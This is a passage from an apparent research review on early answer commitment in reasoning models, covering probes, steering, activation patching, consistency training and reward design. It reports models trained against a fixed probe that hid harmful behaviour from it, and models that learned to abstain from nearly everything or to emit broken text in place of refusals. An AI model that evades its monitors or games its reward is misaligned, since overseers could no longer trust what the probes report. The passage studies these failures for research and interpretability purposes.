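Another approach is to have a model reason along several paths at once, so that one bad start doesn't determine the answer. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, call this problem "tunnel vision". They took a small reasoning model's wrong solutions to competition maths problems, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens, and had the same model continue from there. The model recovered less often when the flawed opening was longer. Wen and colleagues conclude that early tokens commit the model to a line of reasoning. But a longer opening also contains more mistakes, so recovery would decline even if no single early step were especially hard to recover from.

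To train their own model, they collected several solutions to each of about 6,200 problems from stronger models and put a numbered marker at the start of each solution. The model learned to begin a separate path after each marker, without access to the other paths, and then to read all of them and write one final answer. Average accuracy on four maths tests was as follows, with eight paths of up to 16,000 tokens each:

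| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One path, at its best length | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| Vote among eight separate responses | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| ParaThinker | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Most of the benefit came from using eight paths, and a simple vote over eight paths gets that much without new training. Wen and colleagues report an average advantage over voting of 4.3 points for the small model and 2.0 for the larger one, but those averages include runs with two and four paths, where voting is weaker. With eight paths, the larger model's advantage was 0.6 points.

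Parallel paths are also poorly suited to undoing a decision encoded early. All eight start from the same prompt, with the same activations at its last token, and only the markers differ. If the model already favours pneumonia at that token, this preference can influence every path, and a vote or summary may return pneumonia with eight arguments supporting it. Separate paths should help more with mistakes that arise by chance during the reasoning.

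Reinforcement learning can make the paths even less independent. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) found that when models learned parallel reasoning this way, their paths converged on the same approach. In one geometry problem, both paths drew the same conclusion from the same insight. The paths all come from one model, and the reward strengthens whatever approach most reliably gets the right answer, so nothing encourages the paths to differ. The paper proposes penalising paths that begin alike, since the choice of strategy comes early.

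### Rewarding more than one answer

A developer can also reward the list of alternatives itself. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then give three different answers. The reward was the number of those answers in the set of correct ones, with a separate reward for keeping them distinct. In a second version the model also gave each answer a confidence q, and training subtracted the average of

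(q − y)²

where y is 1 if that answer was correct and 0 if not. This term is smallest when the confidence matches the real chance of being right.

One of their tests used short, incomplete patient descriptions, each with a set of plausible diagnoses. Besides training the model in the new way, they took a model with ordinary single-answer training and simply prompted it for three diagnoses. That makes it one of the few direct comparisons between prompting for alternatives and training for them:

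| Training | Prompt | Correct diagnoses found | First diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | One diagnosis, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% |
| Single answer | Three diagnoses | 0.67 | 42% |
| Set of answers | Three diagnoses | 0.79 | 42% |

The prompt slightly lengthened the useful part of the list but made the leading diagnosis worse. Training lengthened it much more but did not improve the leading diagnosis. Lambe's medical students similarly produced better lists but no better final answers. The training result is unsurprising because the reward is the same whether the correct diagnosis is first or third. On programming problems, however, the first answer improved from 29% to 49%, and on questions with missing information it stayed at 19%, so the first answer doesn't have to get worse.

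Asking for several answers doesn't guarantee that they will differ in substance either. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training a model to give several answers enables it to vary them but gives it little incentive to, and that with a fixed reward the variety soon stopped growing. *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a reward for variety that increases during training. Its model outlines one to five candidate solutions and selects one before reasoning in detail. That order seems backwards for keeping alternatives open, because the model has to choose before it does most of its thinking.

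Other researchers reward a model for not answering. Under the usual reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing is free. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this trains models to commit where they shouldn't, and cites a benchmark on which training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, though over only two pairs of models. The simplest correction gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and some value r for abstaining. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering is worth 2p − 1 on average, so it does better to abstain whenever

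p < (1 + r) / 2

*TIAR* (2026) points out that the common choice of r = 0 fixes this threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) leaves r adjustable, and a value of 0.6 would raise the threshold to 80%.

The reward can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes models that learned early in training to abstain from nearly everything. On a question the model never gets right, abstaining always earns more than answering, so it becomes more common. Once every attempt is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and learning stops. TIAR addresses this by making r depend on the model's success rate, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Even a well-chosen r may change only the model's threshold for answering and not the diagnosis it favours, as may have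 happened with the safety prompt in the medical experiments.

### Training a model to ignore a hint

Consistency training aims to reduce early leanings caused by irrelevant parts of the prompt. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 first reasoned through a question with no hint. The researchers added a hint, such as a user's opinion, that favoured a randomly chosen option, and trained the model to produce its original reasoning. They didn't need to know the right answers. The table shows how much more often each bias led the model to a wrong answer, or, for "Are you sure?", how often it abandoned a right one. The control model had the same amount of extra training without hints.

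| Bias | Before training | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Average of eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The model clearly learned something broader than ignoring one kind of sentence, though it was still easy to mislead with an argument. Chua and colleagues asked "Are you sure?" only after right answers, so the result doesn't show whether the trained model still corrected wrong ones. A model that never changed its answer when questioned would do just as well on this test as one that changed only wrong answers.

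Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, moved the training inside the model, where it can act on the state before any response. They ran the original model on the question without the hint, recorded its activations, and trained the model to produce activations close to those when the hint was present. The quantity to minimise was the average of

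‖h(with hint) − h₀(without hint)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that end both prompts, where h₀ comes from the original model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, and on several Gemma models, this made models about as resistant to a user's wrong suggestion as training on text did.

Of the methods here, consistency training comes closest to deliberately changing a model's early decision. It would suit a case where a referral letter had suggested the wrong diagnosis, because it trains the model to compute what it would have computed without that suggestion. But if the model leans towards pneumonia from the symptoms alone, the training will preserve that lean and perhaps make the model less likely to accept a user's sound objection.

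### Penalising the probe

Esakkiraja and colleagues found that probes could predict a model's tool calls before it started reasoning. They suggest penalising the model during training when the probe is highly confident before the reasoning starts, which might push the model to let its reasoning determine the action. They leave the experiment to future work.

To apply the penalty, developers would have to adjust the model's weights directly to lower the probe's confidence. Subtracting that confidence from each reward would have no effect, because every response to a request starts from the same activations and so has the same probe confidence. The subtraction would lower r_i and r̄ equally and cancel out of the advantage. Developers would also need to exempt easy requests, because lowering confidence would not help when the model correctly identifies at once that no tool can play "Baby Shark".

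The larger risk is that the model keeps its early decision in a form the probe can't read. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) observed this effect in models trained against a fixed probe for harmful responses. The penalty fell to zero, but the harmful responses continued. Behaviour improved when the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed. The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest under pressure, raising its score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the type of probe.

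That is a reason to try the proposal with a probe that developers keep refitting, but the two cases differ. Those researchers could refit on a fixed set of labelled examples. A probe for early decisions predicts what the model will go on to do, which changes during training, so developers would have to collect new responses each time. A model can also get a low score without behaving well. Some models in the harmfulness experiments produced broken text instead of refusing, and a model trained to look undecided might likewise become erratic. If developers applied the penalty during the reasoning, the probe might be detecting the candidate the model is about to name, as in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, and the model could learn to mention fewer alternatives.

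To find out whether the penalty had delayed the decision or hidden it, researchers would train a new probe on the finished model and test its behaviour as well:

| Test after training | If the decision comes later | If the decision is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before reasoning | Low confidence | Low confidence |
| New probe, before reasoning | Little better than predicting from the request's words | Still accurate |
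| Action forced before reasoning | Often differs from the final action | Usually matches it |
| Strong contrary fact added during reasoning | Changes the action more often than before training | Changes it no more often |

The new probe isn't enough on its own. After the honesty training, the model's behaviour had improved, but new probes could still detect dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, so a model can still represent something that now influences its behaviour less. A new probe could also fail because the decision had moved into a form that this probe can't detect either. The forced-action and contrary-fact tests are less likely to mislead because they don't depend on finding the right direction in the activations.

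## What experiment would tell a changed decision from a longer justification?

Researchers would ask one reasoning model the same questions under several instructions. For each question, they would record which answer the model favours before it reasons, how that preference develops, and its final answer. They would need access to the model's activations and a set of questions it often gets wrong.

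Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, come closest to this design. They used 100 scenarios with a hidden requirement. In a well-known example, the question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and most leading models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Each scenario had a twin in which the requirement didn't apply. They then tried four prompts, including one to list preconditions and one to check a counterfactual. Across ten models, the prompts raised average accuracy on the original scenarios by only 1 to 4 percentage points and lowered it on the twins by roughly 40 points or more. The prompts got the models to mention the requirement, but often where it was irrelevant.

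The prompts would have looked harmless without the twin cases. The experiment therefore also needs a twin for the invented man with a fever and wide pupils. This second patient would have a cough, crackling lungs and normal pupils, and pneumonia would be the right diagnosis. Li and colleagues did not check whether their prompts changed the answer a model favoured before it reasoned, so that still needs testing.

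### Six versions of the prompt

| Version | What researchers add to the patient's notes | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | Nothing | The model's usual answer and early preference |
| Resampling | Nothing, but the model answers again from scratch | Changes due to chance |
| Length-matched control | "Explain each medical term in plain language before you answer." | The effect of extra text |
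| General doubt | "Your first idea may be wrong. What else could it be?" | The effect of asking for alternatives |
| Structured reflection | A request to list the findings for and against three diagnoses, and those expected but absent, then rank the diagnoses | The effect of weighing the evidence |
| New evidence | "A urine test is positive for cocaine." | Whether facts can change the answer |

A model usually generates text with some randomness, so its answer can change without any new instruction. Researchers could draw eight answers to each question and treat the most common one as the model's usual answer. A wrong answer that appears all eight times is a good candidate for an early commitment, while one that appears three times is closer to a guess. Researchers should also compare answers only within the same question. *ReflCtrl* (2025) points out that responses with more reflection tend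 to be less accurate because models reflect more on hard questions.

The reflection prompt should not favour changing the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes a suitable example, which tells a critic not to assume that an answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one. The new evidence should also be balanced, with some facts that support the model's first answer and others that are irrelevant. If every new fact favoured the right diagnosis, a model that switched whenever it received one would get a perfect score.

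Researchers should place each instruction before the question in some runs and after a first answer in others. Only an instruction placed before the question can affect the early decision. Those runs have no first answer to correct, so researchers would compare the final answer in each with the model's usual answer to the same question.

The later placement needs a neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer the question again." *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026), on language models that act as judges, uses this kind of control to measure the effect of a challenge that favours answer t:

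effect = P(t after the challenge) − P(t after a neutral request)

A prompt to consider alternatives doesn't favour a particular answer, so here the two probabilities would be those of any change.

### Matching the length

The length-matched control is hard to write because even meaningless text can help a model. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots or counting sequences between a question and the model's answer. Without writing any reasoning, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72% on sums that required one remembered fact, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. The activations at the dots contained intermediate results, so the model was using those positions to compute. A reasoning model that already writes thousands of tokens may gain less. Filler placed before the question did not help, so a neutral passage is a safer control if it goes before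 the question.

Some short additions aren't neutral either. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) makes a model continue by appending the word "wait", but "wait" invites the model to doubt what it has just written. *SRPO* (2026) uses a better control. To check that a training method benefited from the content of reflections, it replaced each reflection with one of similar length written for a different problem. The equivalent here would be a list of alternatives written for another patient. Such a list might confuse the model, so if a prompt beats only this control, the confusion may explain its advantage. Explaining the medical terms is less distracting, but it makes the model return to the findings, which might itself improve the diagnosis. Using both controls would therefore reveal more than using either alone.

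Researchers also need to compare the prompt with other uses of the same amount of computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted every token that seven methods generated, including critiques and reflections, and compared each method with a vote among independent answers that used the same total number of tokens. Mirzaei drew 16 answers to each question and used them to estimate how accurate a vote would be at each token count. If one answer takes 300 tokens and three rounds of self-criticism take 1,600, the fair comparison is a vote among about five answers.

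None of the methods reliably beat the vote on two sets of maths problems. The vote scored higher in all 18 comparisons in which a model inspected its own output, though only ten of the differences were statistically reliable. With the largest model, which had 7 billion weights, two methods of rewriting answers scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar result for small programming models. At 7 billion weights, reflecting on a failed attempt did no better than making a fresh one and used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

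These models were small. A vote mainly removes errors that vary from one answer to the next, so prompts to consider alternatives are most likely to outperform it on questions the model consistently gets wrong.

One of Mirzaei's methods also failed without obvious signs. The model had to say whether its answer was correct and reflect only if it said no. The smallest model always said yes, so it never reflected. Researchers should check that the model carried out each instruction before they interpret the result.

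### Following the answer

A probe would read the model's preference at the last token of the prompt. To follow the preference from there, researchers can stop the reasoning after each sentence and force an answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, call these answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning. The last switch is at

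t* = max{i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁}

and everything the model writes after it leaves the answer unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last switch.

In Datta and colleagues' multiple-choice and numerical tasks, the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per response. They filter out these flips by accepting a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences. This filter matters particularly for prompts that request alternatives, because if the reasoning stops just after "cocaine", a forced answer may simply repeat the last diagnosis named.

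Forced answers also show that models can settle early on wrong answers. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that about two-thirds of the reasoning in correct responses came after the answer had settled, compared with 59% in incorrect responses. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives a lower estimate for a small model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of the model's errors, the wrong option was the leading answer by the midpoint of the reasoning and remained so until the end. Neither result shows that the model would have resisted a good objection.

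Token limits can distort these measurements. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, a limit of 1,024 tokens made reasoning appear to reduce wrong answers. But most of the responses without an answer had reached the limit before giving one, and the benefit disappeared at a limit of 4,096. A prompt for alternatives makes responses longer, so a tight limit would cut off more of them and could make the prompt look better than it is.

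### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares the prompt with the length-matched control. The first row applies only when the instruction comes before the question.

| Measure | The prompt changes the early decision or weakens its influence | The prompt only lengthens the justification | The effect depends on the task and the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early probe reading | Favours another answer or is less confident; unchanged if only the influence weakens | Same | Shifts only where the model has an early answer |
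| Forced answers | Differ from the start, or switch more readily after a contrary finding | Settle on the same answer at the same rate | Switch more where the model knows what the finding means |
| Final answer | Changes more often | Changes equally often | Changes more often on some kinds of question |
| Corrections | More, if the changes are well aimed | Same | More where the model has the relevant knowledge |
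| Backfires | Same or fewer if the changes are well aimed, more if they aren't | Same | More where it lacks that knowledge |
| Tokens | Similar to the control | Similar to the control, but more than with no prompt | Similar to the control |

Token counts can't distinguish the hypotheses because the control is designed to match the token count of the request for alternatives. Recording them is still useful for checking that the match worked. If extra text improves answers by itself, the control should do better than the version with no added prompt, and the request for alternatives should do no better than the control.

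To test the third hypothesis, researchers could ask the model separately which drugs widen the pupils, then compare the cases for which it can supply the relevant fact with those for which it can't.

### More changes, no improvement

A prompt can change a model's decisions without improving them. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Researchers then ask it to consider alternatives, or give it the length-matched control, with these invented results:

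| | Alternatives prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 50 | 30 |
| Backfires | 45 | 25 |
| Changes from one wrong answer to another | 25 | 15 |
| All changes | 120 | 70 |
| Final accuracy | 60.5% | 60.5% |

The prompt and the control both leave 605 right answers (600 + 50 − 45 and 600 + 30 − 25), so the prompt does not improve accuracy more than extra text does. It does produce 50 more changes than the control, made up of 20 corrections, 20 backfires and 10 changes between wrong answers. Accuracy alone would not reveal these extra changes, and someone who counted only changes would wrongly conclude that the prompt had made the model considerably more open-minded.

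Signal-detection theory separates these two effects. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use it to study when models act, for example by calling a tool. Two models had almost the same balanced accuracy on one test, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time. The theory describes such behaviour with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

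c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of cases in which the model acts when it should, F is the share in which it acts when it shouldn't, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of case. The criterion, c, measures its bias against acting.

The model should change its first answer when that answer is wrong. With the alternatives prompt, it changes 75 of the 400 wrong first answers (18.8%) and 45 of the 600 right ones (7.5%). With the control, it changes 45 of the wrong ones (11.3%) and 25 of the right ones (4.2%).

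| | Alternatives prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Criterion, c | 1.16 | 1.47 |

With the prompt, the model changes its answers more readily but is hardly any better at identifying the wrong ones. A change from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't help a patient, so researchers might prefer to count only corrections in H. If they do, sensitivity is 0.29 in both columns.

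Even a thousand questions may be too few. On up to 150 of them, the model could answer correctly under one instruction and incorrectly under the other. With 150 such questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so a real two-point improvement could easily go undetected.

In this example, the prompt changes many more answers than the control does, so it does more than lengthen the justification. But these counts don't show whether the model started with a different preference or started with the same one and later abandoned it.

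### Probes that mislead

A probe may detect the name of an alternative rather than a preference for it. Reading the probe before the reasoning starts avoids most of this problem, unless the prompt tells the model to begin with a list of alternatives. In that case, the activations at the last token of the prompt may already represent "pulmonary embolism" because the model is about to write it. Every version of the prompt should therefore tell the model to begin by restating the patient's age and main complaint. Researchers should also train a second probe to predict the next diagnosis the model will name, and check that the two probes give different readings.

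The new evidence creates a similar problem because it contains the word "cocaine". A control could mention cocaine without implying that the patient took it, for example by saying that the hospital also runs a clinic for cocaine users. If the probe shifts just as much after that sentence, it is responding to the word.

A probe trained without the added prompt may also fail when the prompt is present. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations, and a follow-up question adds a turn. But in *Legible Failures* (2026), probes still beat the models' own confidence in all six models tested, without retraining, when the inputs had unfamiliar vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. None of those changes added an instruction to reason differently.

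The remedy is to train a new probe for each version of the prompt and test every probe on every version. If the original probe becomes less accurate under the alternatives prompt but a retrained one does well, the prompt has changed how the model represents its answer, and the original probe's reading is weak evidence about the decision. If both do badly, the model may have no early answer under that prompt, or it may have one that these probes can't detect. Researchers could test the probes' sensitivity by adding a weak artificial signal, as in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

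The retrained probe's label is the final answer under the new prompt, so the probe could learn which questions tend to lead to a change during the reasoning, even if nothing has changed at the start. A classifier given only the question's text would help detect this. Forcing the model to answer before any reasoning is another check, since those answers come from the model itself.

### Transplanting the early state

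Activation patching tests whether a prompt works through the early state. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from another run, then observing the effect on the output. At layer ℓ, the replacement is

h_target^(ℓ) ← h_source^(ℓ)

The layers above continue the computation from the new values. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this method to two prompts that differ only in their instruction, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for an immediate answer. The researchers copied activations from the reasoning run into the last token of the immediate-answer prompt. The model always wrote its most likely next word, so any change in its answer came from the copied activations.

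For a consider-the-alternative prompt, researchers would transplant in both directions. If the prompt works by changing the early decision, the prompted state should produce the new answer in a run without the instruction, and the unprompted state should restore the old answer in a run with it. Suppose that the model diagnoses cocaine-induced ischaemia in 10% of unprompted runs, 40% of prompted runs, and 34% of unprompted runs with the prompted state. The early state then carries

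(34 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 80%

of the effect. If the transplant left the rate at 10%, the effect probably arose during the reasoning.

However, the prompted state may contain the instruction as well as a changed decision. After the transplant, the unprompted model might start listing alternatives and reach the new answer that way. Researchers should also force an answer immediately after the transplant, before the model can reason. If it still says pneumonia, the transplant probably carried the instruction rather than a changed decision.

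A transplant at one token may also be too small, because later tokens can still draw on the original notes. When the instruction comes before the notes, researchers can transplant the activations at every word of the notes, since those words are the same in both runs. Replacing the instruction with a neutral passage of equal length in the other run would keep the words in the same positions. Even large transplants often work only partly. Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored activations at 100 dots, and the model gave the other run's answer in 13% of cases on one task and 6% on another. On the second task, the transplant changed 35% of answers, so most of the changes came from damage rather than from transferring the other run's answer. A study should count how often the specific new answer appears and compare that with how often it appears after transplants from unrelated questions.

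Li and colleagues transplanted activations from a prompt that stated the hidden requirement into one that didn't, and the effect depended heavily on the model. In Qwen3-14B, the transplant multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600, with a much smaller effect on the twins. In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect, although a probe could detect with 88% accuracy whether the requirement applied. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that conclusions can vary with the measure and method, and that some methods put a model into abnormal states. Researchers should choose their measure and method before they see the results.

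### How hard a push it takes

A prompt might leave a model's favourite answer in place but make it easier to overturn. Researchers can measure this by gradually increasing the steering strength until the answer flips. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call, they flipped 10% of decisions at a strength of 4, 26% at 8 and 49% at 12, so flipping half took a strength of about 12. If a consider-the-alternative prompt lowered that strength to 8 and the length-matched control didn't, the prompt would have weakened the early decisions even if every unsteered answer stayed the same.

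The raw strength can mislead when a prompt changes the size of the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues had to use strengths of up to 30 in one setting because the activations there were much larger. A better measure is the size of the push relative to the activations it changes:

dose = |α| ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

Researchers should push in both directions and include random pushes of the same size. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports such a test on a Qwen model that had to choose between two documents as the source of its answer. The model normally chose the second document 51.5% of the time. Pushing one way raised that share to 74.7%, pushing the other way lowered it to 32.2%, and random pushes left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

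Some answers won't flip at any useful dose. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted ordinary strengths, and extreme strengths often made the text incoherent. For such an answer, researchers should record the required dose as greater than the largest one at which the model still writes sensibly. They should also stop steering when the reasoning begins.

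A model that resists steering might still respond to reasons, so the experiment should also vary the strength of the evidence. The model could first diagnose pneumonia from the original notes, then receive increasingly strong evidence: a reminder of the wide pupils, a friend's report of drug use, and finally the positive test. In separate runs, it would receive the same facts together with the notes. Suppose the friend's report leads the model to diagnose cocaine-induced ischaemia when it comes with the notes, but not when it comes after the model has favoured pneumonia. Then committing early has made the model resist evidence that would otherwise have persuaded it. If a prompt removed this difference, it would have weakened the early commitment.

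### What existing studies measured

Researchers have used nearly every part of this design, but none of the studies below combined a prompt to reconsider with an early reading of the model's answer.

| Study | Prompt to reconsider | Early probe | Forced answers | Corrections and backfires | Length or compute control | Activations changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes, including a counterfactual check | For the hidden requirement, not the answer | No | Gains and harm on paired scenarios | For hints, not for the prompts | Transplanted |
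| Mirzaei | Yes, self-criticism and reflection | No | No | Accuracy only | Yes, by total tokens | No |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Flips counted, but not by correctness | No | Steered at three strengths |
| *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* | No | Yes | Only with all reasoning removed | Flips from right answers only | No | Steered at many strengths |
| Boppana and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
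| Datta and colleagues | No | Only to stop the reasoning early | Yes, after every sentence | Switches counted, but not by correctness | No | No |
| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* | No | Only during the reasoning | Yes, after every sentence | No | No | No |
| *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* | No | Yes | No | No | No | Transplanted; steering failed its check |
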